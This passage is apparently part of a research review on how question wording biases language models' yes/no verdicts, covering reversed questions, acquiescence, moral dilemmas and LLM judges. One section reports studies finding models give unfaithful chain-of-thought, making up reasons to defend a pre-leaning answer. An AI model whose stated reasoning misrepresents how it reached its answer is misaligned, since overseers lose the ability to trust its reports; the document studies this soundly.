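In the table, "offset" means the part of the log-odds that comes from the question or format instead of the material.

| Test | Typical answer | Distorted report | Question as evidence | Views that can remain tied |
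|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the question | Contradictions on ambiguous material | The same | The same, if the wordings hint at different things | All three |
| Use neutral labels or free text | Offset shrinks or stays | Offset disappears | Offset stays | Typical answer and question as evidence, if it stays |
| Say that a coin chose the wording | Little change | No change | Offset shrinks | Typical answer and distorted report |
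| Attribute the question to someone with no stake | Little change | No change | Effect of the asker's wishes disappears; evidence remains if that person read the material | All three, if that person read the material and nothing changes |
| Train on lopsided answers | Lean follows the question form and carries over to new labels | Any lean stays with "yes" and "no" | Lean carries over but shrinks after a coin toss | Typical answer and question as evidence, without the coin toss |
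| Copy the comment's activations | Little change | Little change | Verdict moves towards that of the other wording | Typical answer and distorted report |

All of these tests work best on ambiguous material. Huang points out that a model whose answers are already near 0% or 100% can look robust only because its bias is too small to change them.

Several kinds of offset may be present at once, so it helps to combine tests. In the example with log-odds of 2.5 and 0.5, the two constants add up to 3.0. Suppose the sum falls to 1.8 when balanced letters replace "yes" and "no", and to 0.6 when the prompt also mentions a coin toss. If the effects are additive, 1.2 came from the answer words and 1.2 from the choice of question. Mentioning the coin toss while keeping "yes" and "no" would test whether they are additive. The remaining 0.6 could reflect prior odds, but only the training experiment could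 show that it depends on how often people give that answer.

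## What happens when the question is reversed

Reversing the question can't settle which view is right, since all three predict contradictions on ambiguous material. But researchers have run this test far more often than any of the others, and the direction of the contradictions is informative as well as their number. Let $y$ be the share of pairs in which a model answers "yes" to both questions and $n$ the share in which it answers "no" to both. In every other pair, exactly one answer is "yes". The overall share of "yes" answers is therefore

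$$s = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{y - n}{2}.$$

A consistent model has $s = 1/2$ on any material, so an experimenter can measure a lean towards "yes" or "no" without knowing the correct labels. The contradiction rate, $y + n$, also sets a minimum error rate. One of the two answers in a contradictory pair must be wrong, so a model that contradicts itself on 10% of pairs gets at least 5% of its answers wrong.

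### Fourteen judges on four tasks

Hwang and colleagues had each model judge 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 300 responses for jailbreaks, 1,000 comments for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for grammar. The reversed questions replaced "truthful" with "not truthful", "provide" with "avoid", "toxic" with "non-toxic" and "correct" with "incorrect". The models always gave a one-sentence rationale, followed by "Yes" or "No".

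The table gives the percentage of contradictory pairs for eight of the models. The last column gives the lean, which is how many percentage points the share of "yes" answers lay above or below 50%. The three OpenAI models listed came out in 2025 and the others in 2024.

| Model | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.10 | 6.67 | 3.20 | 6.80 | 5.69 | −0.83 |
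| GPT-5 | 5.60 | 10.67 | 2.10 | 4.70 | 5.77 | −1.38 |
| o4-mini | 8.60 | 11.67 | 3.50 | 6.50 | 7.57 | −0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.30 | 11.00 | 4.80 | 2.90 | 7.00 | +2.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.50 | 5.46 | 3.20 | 7.40 | 7.89 | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.80 | 12.67 | 70.90 | 4.30 | 26.42 | −3.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.70 | 63.00 | 44.94 | 45.40 | 59.51 | −18.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.36 | 80.08 | 34.18 | 91.55 | 66.29 | +0.19 |

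Coin tosses would produce contradictions in 50% of pairs. The smallest Llama model contradicted itself on 91.55% of the grammar pairs, so it must have been repeating an answer word or missing the difference between "correct" and "incorrect". Larger models tend to contradict themselves less, but Qwen 2.5 14B did so on 70.90% of the toxicity pairs, compared with 5.70% for the next smaller model in its family and 8.31% for the next larger one.

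The lean is small for the best models, but they also contradict themselves less often. Combining the lean with the task sizes shows that GPT-5 answered "no" twice in about 3.7% of all pairs and "yes" twice in about 1.0%. Llama 3.3 70B leaned the other way, with "yes" twice in about 6.6% of pairs and "no" twice in about 1.8%. For each model, roughly four out of five contradictions were in the direction of its lean. A lean near zero doesn't prove that a model is consistent. The smallest Llama model contradicted itself very often, but its double "yes" and double "no" answers balanced out.

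All four Llama models leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI models towards "no", while the Qwen models leaned in different directions. After subtracting each model's overall lean, Hwang and colleagues still found differences between tasks. Grammar and toxicity questions drew more "yes" answers, and jailbreak and truthfulness questions drew more "no" answers.

### Agreeing and disagreeing about contracts

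Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect and tests whether language models show it too. Braun used five models, mostly from 2024, and nine tasks built on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some tasks required little legal knowledge, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term.

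Each question came in five wordings. The neutral one offered two named options, for example "Valid" or "Void". The other four were a plain yes/no question about the first option (option A) and three questions that began "Do you agree that...?", "Don't you agree that...?" and "Do you disagree that...?"

In English, replacing the named options with a plain yes/no question increased the number of verdicts for option B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model, which is the opposite of acquiescence. Braun also reports more "no" answers to "Do you disagree...?" in four of the five models, even though "no" now means agreement. In Llama 3.3 70B, the number of "no" answers fell by 83%. He concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

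The result for "disagree" depends on an odd comparison. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose option B in the neutral wording, but "no, I don't disagree that the clause is valid" means the same as choosing option A. When compared with the number of option A choices instead, the number of "no" answers was lower in all five models, as the table shows for the roughly 3,400 English questions. The last column pools the answers to "agree" and "disagree", which form a reversed pair.

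| Model | Option A, neutral wording | "Yes" to "agree" (option A) | "No" to "disagree" (option A) | Share of "yes", both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 1,390 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 734 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,605 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 269 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,476 | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o leaned very slightly towards "no". These directions match those Hwang and colleagues found for the Llama and OpenAI models, but contradict Braun's conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B must have answered "yes" to both questions for at least 30% of the texts.

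In Braun's data, models chose option A less often in yes/no form than when the prompt named both options. That may not be a bias towards "no", because the neutral wording had problems too. When Llama 3.1 8B had to label contract clauses "Cap" or "Uncapped", depending on whether they limited someone's liability, it chose "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses, with 50% accuracy. With the yes/no question, it answered "yes" for only 456 and its accuracy rose to 80%, so many of the extra "no" answers were correct. The neutral wording may have favoured "Cap" because of the word itself or because it was always printed first.

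The printed order of the options is a problem for the yes/no wordings as well. Braun's prompts and those of Hwang and colleagues always put "No" after "Yes", so a preference for the last option would look just like a preference for "no". Huang varied the printed order and the answer word independently to tell the two preferences apart.

### Moral dilemmas put to models and people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on the same questions. Dolan (2025) describes its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. One dilemma was whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices.

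A model that answers "no" to such a question may prefer inaction, or it may prefer the word "no". Reversing the question distinguishes the two. Suppose a model is asked in one conversation whether to report the wrongdoing, and in another whether to keep quiet about it. A model that prefers inaction answers "no" and then "yes", while one that prefers the word "no" answers "no" both times, which means it recommends keeping quiet in the first conversation and reporting in the second.

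The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and they also leaned towards "no". Cheung told 404 Media that the lean towards "no" was "quite surprising", because people don't show it. In the preprint's abstract, Cheung and colleagues exempted GPT-4o from this lean. The second study repeated the test with 474 new participants and rewritten dilemmas, and the third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The models' advice again changed with the wording, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

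People do lean towards "yes" in opinion surveys, though. So the comparison shows only that they had no similar lean on these dilemmas, not that they are free of wording effects.

In the final study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version leaned strongly towards "no". The base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed no such lean. This result fits poorly with the original typical-answer view, because a base model has learned little besides what people usually write. It fits better with the amended view, in which later training sets the prior odds. However, a base model that barely understood the dilemmas might also look unbiased if its answers scattered evenly between "yes" and "no".

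### Sums with a cue word in the question

A moral dilemma has no answer key, so when a model gives two contradictory answers, it's hard to know which is wrong. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) instead uses arithmetic problems, whose answers can be checked. Each of its 300 problems describes two people, A and B. In a typical problem, one person cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday, for a total of 28 hours. The model has to say whether B's total is more than, less than or equal to A's.

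Shafiei and colleagues asked each question in 14 ways. Some wordings were neutral, and others contained "more", "less" or "equal", either in a direct question such as "Did Person A spend more...?" or in a remark such as "Person A often spends more..." This cue came at the beginning or the end of the prompt. To measure drift towards "more", they counted how often the model answered "more" when that was wrong.

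When six models from 2024 and early 2025 had to answer in one word, most shifted towards the answer the wording suggested. Models wrongly answered "equal" up to 94% of the time when a remark or question contained that word, but almost never did so after neutral wording. The shift was generally smaller in larger models. Neutral wording still produced many errors, with wrong "more" answers ranging from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for a small Qwen model.

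Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't fit the pattern of repeating the cue. With the cue at the beginning, it wrongly answered "more" in 26% of cases after neutral wording, 20% after a direct question with "more", and 51% after a remark with "less". One possible reason is that the remark is about Person A, while the answer is about Person B. If A often spends less, B probably spends more. A model that had no room to work out the sum could have used the remark as evidence, as the question-as-evidence view predicts.

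Letting the models reason in free text brought most of the error rates below 30%. The improvement was less reliable when they had to put their reasoning and answer into labelled fields. Shafiei and colleagues read some of those replies and found that the models had often done the sum correctly but stated the result using the question's comparison word. If B spent more and the prompt stressed "less", a model might write that A spent less than B. That statement is true, but the scoring recorded "less" when the expected answer was "more". The question's wording distorted how the models reported the result, but the scoring method also contributed to the errors.

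### Swapping two places on a map

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) reversed questions by swapping the two things being compared. One pair asks whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and whether the Salar is south of the river. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answers are "no" and "yes".

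Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the swapped question in 126 of 200. In the published example, it answered the first question with a good argument based on comparing hemispheres. For the swapped question, it dropped that argument and claimed that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

The full test had 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and other things, and each of 15 models answered every question ten times after reasoning step by step. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

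1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions with the same property and comparison, such as "released later than", the model's answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 7.42%. Models that reason at length before replying had much lower rates. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget 0.04% (two pairs). These rates are not comparable with those of Hwang and colleagues, who counted every contradictory pair of single answers. A model could contradict itself fairly often by chance without ever meeting Arcuschin's conditions.

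Ambiguous questions caused many of the apparent contradictions. After Arcuschin and colleagues improved their filter for such questions over five rounds of checking, the share of pairs flagged as contradictory fell from 3.2–19.6%, depending on the model, to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that around 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, which would be enough to account for every flagged pair in the best models. Whether a comment is toxic is far more open to interpretation than which of two places is further south, so contradiction rates for judges call for even more caution.

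More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more flagged pairs with a budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. With the short budget, it replied "unknown" at least once to 27.1% of the questions, usually for lack of information. With the long budget, that fell to 6.5%. Arcuschin and colleagues read the replies and found cases where the model, given the longer budget, made up reasons to answer "yes" or "no". About 80% of the long-budget contradictions were on questions that the model had sometimes declined to answer with the short budget. All three views predict contradictions on questions like these, where the model has little information.

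### Does the reasoning produce the verdict or defend it?

Arcuschin and colleagues had a model sort the flagged pairs to see whether the wording had changed the rationale or only the answer that followed it. In a typical model, 52% of the pairs differed only in the stated facts, such as the release date given for the same film. Another 18% used the same facts but a different argument, and most of the rest differed in both. Less often, the reasoning was identical and the model failed to reverse its final answer. On these questions, errors in the final answer alone explain few of the contradictions, so the narrowest form of the distorted-report view fails.

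A changed rationale could have two explanations. The model may lean towards an answer first and then find facts to support it, which is rationalisation. Or the order of the names may affect which facts it recalls, in which case the wrong verdict does result from the stated reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues favour rationalisation but say they have not established the direction of cause and effect.

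They point out that faulty recall can't explain the 18% of pairs with the same facts. They also report that probes could partly predict the bias from a model's internal state before any reasoning. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the bias belongs to a kind of question, such as "released later than", which is visible in the prompt. A probe that only detected the kind of question could predict the bias even if the model had not yet settled on an answer.

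*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this more directly by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for an immediate answer. If the answer stops changing after a certain sentence, the later sentences were probably written after the conclusion was reached. Applied to the river and the salt flat, the test would show whether Gemini's answer was already "no" before it wrote anything about continents.

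An early commitment isn't always a fault, though. A model that has learned that India lies north of Argentina can answer correctly without reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly when they held a strong belief about the question. Reasoning that misrepresented how the model got its answer was more common when the belief was weak.

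The arithmetic results are hard to explain if reasoning only defends an answer the model has already chosen, because answers changed, mostly for the better, when models could work through the sums. Reasoning helps less where there is nothing to calculate. Among the judges that Hwang and colleagues tested, the reasoning model o4-mini contradicted itself on 7.57% of pairs, and GPT-4o, which does not reason before it replies, did so on 7.61%. The models differ in other ways, but a large benefit from reasoning should still have been visible. Whether a description of a video game counts as "concrete guidance" depends on where one draws the line, and a fluent writer can argue for either answer.

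### Missing the "not"

So far, a contradictory pair of answers has counted as a sign of bias. It could also mean that the model failed to process the negation. If a model reads "Is it non-toxic?" as "Is it toxic?", it will give the same answer to both questions even if it has no bias towards any word.

Current models have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" and similar expressions into open questions. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", so any city except Madrid was an acceptable answer. Among the questions each model had answered correctly in their original form, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the remaining cases, the models repeated their original answer, such as "Madrid".

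To find out why, Yoon and colleagues compared the internal states of open models with and without the negation. By the end of the prompt, the negation had shifted the state in much the same direction for many kinds of questions. Subtracting this shift from the state of Gemma 3 12B restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens a default alternative of the right type, such as "Paris". The suppression fails if the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, so the models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

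This gives an experimenter a way to tell missed negations from the offsets in the three views. The offsets cause contradictions on ambiguous material, whereas missed negations should be most common where the model is confident. The answer words should differ too:

| Cause | Clearly toxic comment | Ambiguous comment | Clearly harmless comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses the negation | "Yes" twice | The same answer twice | "No" twice |
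| The model leans towards "yes" | Consistent | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
| The model leans towards "no" | Consistent | "No" twice | Consistent |

The smallest Llama model's results on grammar look like the first row, since it contradicted itself on nearly every sentence and its answers had almost no overall lean toward "yes" or "no". But the totals would be the same if it tended to say "yes" on some tasks and "no" on others, and Hwang and colleagues don't list the two kinds of contradiction separately for each task.

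GPT-5's reasons for its contradictory answers about the video game and the charity fit the reversed questions, so the contradictions didn't come from missing the negations. If GPT-5 had overlooked "avoid" in the question about the game, it would have defended its second "Yes" by writing that the description did give guidance.

The open questions probably make the problem look worse than it is for labelling. People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model could reasonably treat it as a typing error. "Is this comment non-toxic?" is an ordinary question, and GPT-5 gave contradictory answers to only 2.10% of the toxicity pairs.

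Contradictions also occur without negation, as when Gemini failed after the river and the salt flat were swapped. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) reversed questions about stereotypes by making them favourable or unfavourable. A short scenario mentions two people from different groups, and the question is, in effect, which of them deserves praise or blame. The scenario doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "Unknown". Across eight small open models, measured bias was on average about twice as large with unfavourable questions as with favourable ones.

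Some of these models tended to give the same answer to opposite questions, much like a model that says "yes" to both. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored 28.1 for unfavourable questions, meaning its answers followed the stereotype, and −13.3 for favourable ones, meaning they went against it. Both scores come from naming the disabled person too often. A preference for the word "yes" or "no" can't be the cause, because the answer to these questions was a person.

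Lim and colleagues also reduced the gap between the two wordings by 92% on this benchmark by having the model consider the opposite wording, write itself a guideline for fair answers and then revise its reply. This supports the worry that merely mentioning the other wording makes a model more consistent, though here the model also had the fairness guideline to help it.

Some evidence suggests that when a model answers a negated question wrongly, the error can occur after it has reached a judgment. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) fitted a readout of internal activations to models' verdicts on plain yes/no questions. When negating a question changed the verdict, the readout taken during the negated question still predicted the original verdict well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.953.

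### What a lean towards "no" rules out

A model with a general habit of agreeing, known as acquiescence, would answer "yes" to both a question and its reverse. When GPT-5 erred, it mostly answered "no" to both, as did the chat models with moral dilemmas. So neither acquiescence nor the kind of sycophancy where a model affirms whatever the user's question suggests can explain question-framing bias.

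This result is compatible with the typical-answer view, because the usual answer to a question may be "no". But it doesn't support the view, because a result in the opposite direction would fit equally well. For it to count as evidence, the view's defenders would have to say in advance which questions usually get a "no".

Hwang and colleagues' results allow a partial check, since all fourteen models answered the same questions. If a lean comes from what people usually write after a question, models that learned from similar web text should lean the same way on it. The leans of the four tasks seem to fit this prediction, because they remain after subtracting each model's own lean. But they are averages over all the models, so a few erratic small models could have had a large influence. The question-as-evidence view can explain these leans too, if models treat a question about jailbreaks or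 truthfulness as evidence against whatever the question proposes.

Llama models favoured "yes" and OpenAI models favoured "no" on identical questions. The habits of people on the web can't explain this difference, but each company's later training could, either by changing the prior odds or by making one answer word more likely in general. In their final study, Cheung and colleagues also attribute the lean to later training.

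Arcuschin and colleagues, however, found a different effect of training. Their base model, Llama 3.1 70B, flagged contradictions on 3.25% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 2.09%. Some of the bias on factual comparisons must therefore exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Takayama and colleagues likewise saw signs that pretrained models tend to say "yes". The simplest explanation that fits these findings is that the offset has at least two parts, one that models pick up from text and another that depends on how a developer turns them into assistants.

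Results for models from mid-2026 or later are scarce. Huang tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 reasoning configurations on moral dilemmas, and found that asking for reasoning changed but did not remove the biases tied to the form of the answer. Qwen3.8-27B also contradicted itself under both readouts that Li and colleagues tried. No published study seems to have repeated the toxicity and jailbreak tests on current models, so the figures of 2% to 12% for OpenAI's 2025 models on those two tasks may be too high or too low for the judges now in use.

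## Separating the verdict from the word, the label and the position

A model that answers "no" to both halves of a reversed pair may favour the word "no", whichever option comes last, or disagreeing. Repeating the prompt "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" doesn't reveal which, because all three preferences lead to the same token every time. Cheung and colleagues found that chat models leaned towards "no" on moral dilemmas, but any of the three could have been the cause.

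Huang designed an experiment to separate the verdict from the word, the label and the position. It uses twenty dilemmas that set a moral rule against better consequences, including cases of assisted suicide and tyrannicide. Nineteen are word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in 23 configurations, which differ in how much the model may reason before answering. Between June and August 2026, Huang collected 1,353,104 answers, each in a fresh conversation. Several models often refused to answer two veterinary dilemmas, so the main results use the other eighteen. About 1.2 million answers were to binary questions. The others were ratings and free-text decisions, which show which side a model favors without a yes/no answer.

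### One pair in two printed orders

The basic pair is "Do you approve...?" and "Do you oppose...?", followed by the same action. Let $p_+$ be the share of "yes" answers to the first question and $p_-$ the share of "no" answers to the second. Both of these answers endorse the action. Huang combines them into

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The stance $z$ runs from −1, when the model always rejects the action, to 1, when it always endorses it. The bias $b$ is the share of double "yes" answers minus the share of double "no" answers. It is zero for a consistent model and negative for one that answers "no" too often. It is twice the lean in Hwang and colleagues' results, so GPT-5's lean of −1.38 percentage points is a $b$ of about −0.03.

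Huang also reversed the printed order of the options to separate the effect of the word from that of its position. The table gives a worked example of one dilemma, using invented numbers.

| Options as printed | "Yes" to "approve" ($p_+$) | "No" to "oppose" ($p_-$) | $z$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.90 |
| "no or yes" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.50 |

The stance is neutral in both rows, even though the model nearly always answers "no". The average of the two biases, −0.70, measures the bias towards the word "no" regardless of its position. Half the difference between them, −0.20, measures the bias towards the last option. An experimenter who used only the usual order would see −0.90 and could not separate the two effects.

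These numbers are close to the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. Its total bias in the usual order was −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. A $b$ of −0.91 means the model answered "yes" to fewer than one question in twenty, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because Huang's software could read only 81% of this model's answers, and only 56% for "oppose" questions with "no" printed first.

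### Letters in place of "yes" and "no"

Reversing the printed order still leaves two explanations for the −0.70. Sonnet 4.5 may favour the word "no", or it may avoid affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang therefore told the models to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Two verbs, two letter assignments and two printed orders make eight prompts. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position, leaving a pull towards affirming or denying that Huang calls verdict attachment. A pull towards affirming is acquiescence.

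The table gives Huang's results for seven configurations. In the first three columns, a negative number indicates a pull towards "no" or the last option. In the fourth, a positive number indicates a pull towards affirming. The last column gives the size of the preference for one letter over the other, but not its direction.

| Model | Total, usual order | Word | Position | Affirming, with letters | Letter preference |
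|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | 0.12 |
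| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The first three models show a large bias when they answer "yes" or "no", but almost no tendency to affirm or deny when they answer with letters. Their bias therefore came mostly from the answer word and its position, as the distorted-report view predicts. If a hint in the question had caused it, the bias would have remained after the switch to letters. The typical-answer view can explain the word effect as a habit of writing "No" after such questions. The position effect is harder to explain this way, since there is no obvious reason for people's usual answer to depend on whether "no" comes first or last in the instructions.

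But Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5 strongly preferred one letter, whatever it stood for. The Royal Society's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes a study with a similar result, in which models' moral answers changed when the options were called "Case 1" instead of "(A)". The estimate of +0.04 for Sonnet 4.5 also rests on only eleven dilemmas, because the others had too few readable answers.

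Sonnet 4.5's preference extends beyond the English word. The pull towards the negative label was 0.60 when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", and 0.71 when they were the Chinese words for "yes" and "no", though on only eight dilemmas. These labels don't separate word from meaning well, because half the prompts assign "I do not" to the affirmative answer. A model that ignores this odd instruction and uses the label in its ordinary sense will appear to favour a label when it is rejecting the action.

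### Acquiescence that a reversal test misses

GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming when the answers were labelled with letters, although it looks almost unbiased in an ordinary reversal test. Given its stance in the same test, this means it affirmed that it approved in about 57% of cases and that it opposed in about 85%. These shares add up to 142%, whereas a consistent model's would add up to 100%. The pull was similar with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so it has little to do with the letter A.

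A pull towards affirming may not have shown with "yes" and "no" because another bias cancelled it. Luna's pull towards the word was −0.03. If Luna also had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming, the word "no" would have to pull by about 0.45 in the opposite direction.

A follow-up by Huang allows a rough check. Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb, so that one version asked about taking the action and the other about taking the alternative. With letters, Luna's pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the new 95% interval included zero. Its pull towards the word "no" grew from 0.03 to 0.29. The same subtraction gives 0.42 for the word itself, close to the earlier 0.45, so Luna may have a fairly steady preference for "no" that the approve/oppose questions hid. These estimates are imprecise, though. The interval for the original affirming pull runs from 0.27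 to 0.58, and the two pulls need not add up exactly.

The narrow form of the distorted-report view can't explain Luna's tendency to affirm, because the tendency isn't tied to a particular word, letter or position. The other two views can explain it. Luna may have learned that people usually affirm when asked such questions, or it may treat "Do you oppose this?" as evidence that there is something to oppose. Under both views, the tendency could also shrink when the question changes.

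Someone torn over assisted suicide might approve of it in one respect and oppose it in another. Huang treats "approve" and "oppose" as intended opposites but acknowledges that this is an assumption. If they are not strict opposites, part of Luna's +0.42 is ambivalence rather than contradiction. The prompts also still contain the words "yes" and "no", in the instructions that define the letters. Typed decision models showed that a label can influence a system just by being in its input, so a preference for whichever letter stands next to "yes" would look the same as acquiescence.

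Changing the question also affected the Claude models. When Huang completely rewrote it, the pull towards the word "no" rose from 0.70 to 0.85 in Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.40 to 0.58 in Haiku 4.5. So each figure in the table depends on both the model and how the question was asked.

In the title of the paper's first version, Huang attributed the yes/no bias to answer order and wording and ruled out a change in moral judgment. Huang also reported that the pull towards affirming or denying was close to zero in every frontier model. The yes/no tests in that version covered Claude Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. The revision added Luna and GPT-5.4-mini, among others, and the claim no longer held. Huang now writes that the mixture of biases varies between models, with no consistent trend by size or generation, so no fixed correction will repair a score from a single wording. The original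 explanation still works well for several Claude models, but it doesn't hold for language models in general.

### Why a small bias may only mean easy questions

Since wording matters mainly on ambiguous material, a test made up of easy cases can give even a very sensitive model a small $b$. To separate the model from the test, Huang fitted the formula

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

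Here $\theta$ is the model's stance on a dilemma, taken from its ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The susceptibility $m$ is how far the wording moves the model along that scale. The decisiveness $s$ sets how sharply the answer changes as $\theta$ passes zero, and a small $s$ means a decisive model.

Take $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$. On a dilemma where the model is torn ($\theta = 0$), the two shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and $b$ is 0.46. On a dilemma with $\theta = 0.8$, they are 0.99 and 0.95, and $b$ is 0.04. The same model would look badly biased on the first dilemma and nearly consistent on the second.

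In log-odds, this is the earlier model with a contribution from the material, $\theta/s$, and a constant of $m/s$ for each of the two questions. We could not separate the material's contribution from the constants using reworded questions alone. Huang separates them by taking $\theta$ from the ratings and assuming that both questions have the same constant. The solution depends on both steps being sound. If being asked to rate an action also makes a model judge it more harshly, the ratings contain part of the hint they are supposed to exclude.

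Three models showed a small bias for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a sensitivity to the word "no" should have been easy to see, but the fit gave an $m$ of only −0.03. The interval, from −0.12 to 0.09, still leaves room for a moderate effect, and the model had a clear pull towards affirming when it answered with letters. Gemini 3 Flash was undecided on only three dilemmas. Its fit suggests a sizeable pull towards "no" and a smaller one towards the first option, but its firm opinions mostly concealed them. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data provide little information about its susceptibility.

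Huang tested the formula by predicting the bias of Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas before reading its yes/no answers to them. The predicted pulls were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for the position, and the observed pulls were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For the position, assuming the earlier average would have been more accurate than using the formula. The test supports the idea of a general susceptibility, but these fits can't correct an individual label.

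### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before the answer reduced the largest biases. Total bias moved towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02, but the pull towards the word "no" did not clearly change. Some of GPT-5.4-mini's bias appeared only with reasoning. Its total was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

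Luna's total hardly changed with reasoning effort, at −0.08 for none, −0.07 for low and −0.09 for high. Its pull towards affirming with letters fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22 across the same settings. An evaluator who looked only at the reversed pairs would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

The reasoning setting a developer chooses doesn't always determine how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and with a budget of 8,000 tokens it typically used seven tokens. At maximum effort, the median was 656 tokens. A study that compares "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" may therefore be comparing two nearly identical conditions.

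The fits for Haiku 4.5 suggest how reasoning helps. With reasoning, its susceptibility $m$ fell by 59%, but $m/s$, the offset in log-odds, went from −1.11 to −1.21, so the pull towards "no" was about as strong as before. The model's own stance, however, counted for roughly 2.7 times as much. On the distorted-report view, a clearer judgment outweighed the same preference for a word. The description on the typical-answer view is almost identical, with stronger evidence from the material and the same prior odds, and these numbers give no reason to prefer either.

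### Decisions in the model's own words

If the answer word causes the trouble, a model could answer without one. In another part of the experiment, Huang asked models what they would do and told them to state one course of action in their own words, without "yes", "no" or a letter. Judge models from two families then recorded which course of action each response chose. This part covered 21 of the 23 configurations and 23,035 responses.

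The models seldom avoided the decision. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of the responses, and they agreed on 99.3% of those that both scored. They never recorded opposite choices in the 22,471 cases where both found one, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a response had committed to a choice. Swapping the order of the options in the judges' prompt changed none of 2,257 committed verdicts, and using neutral labels changed none of 1,123. Judges can evidently be very consistent when the text states a decision outright, which is much easier to judge than whether a reply contains "concrete guidance".

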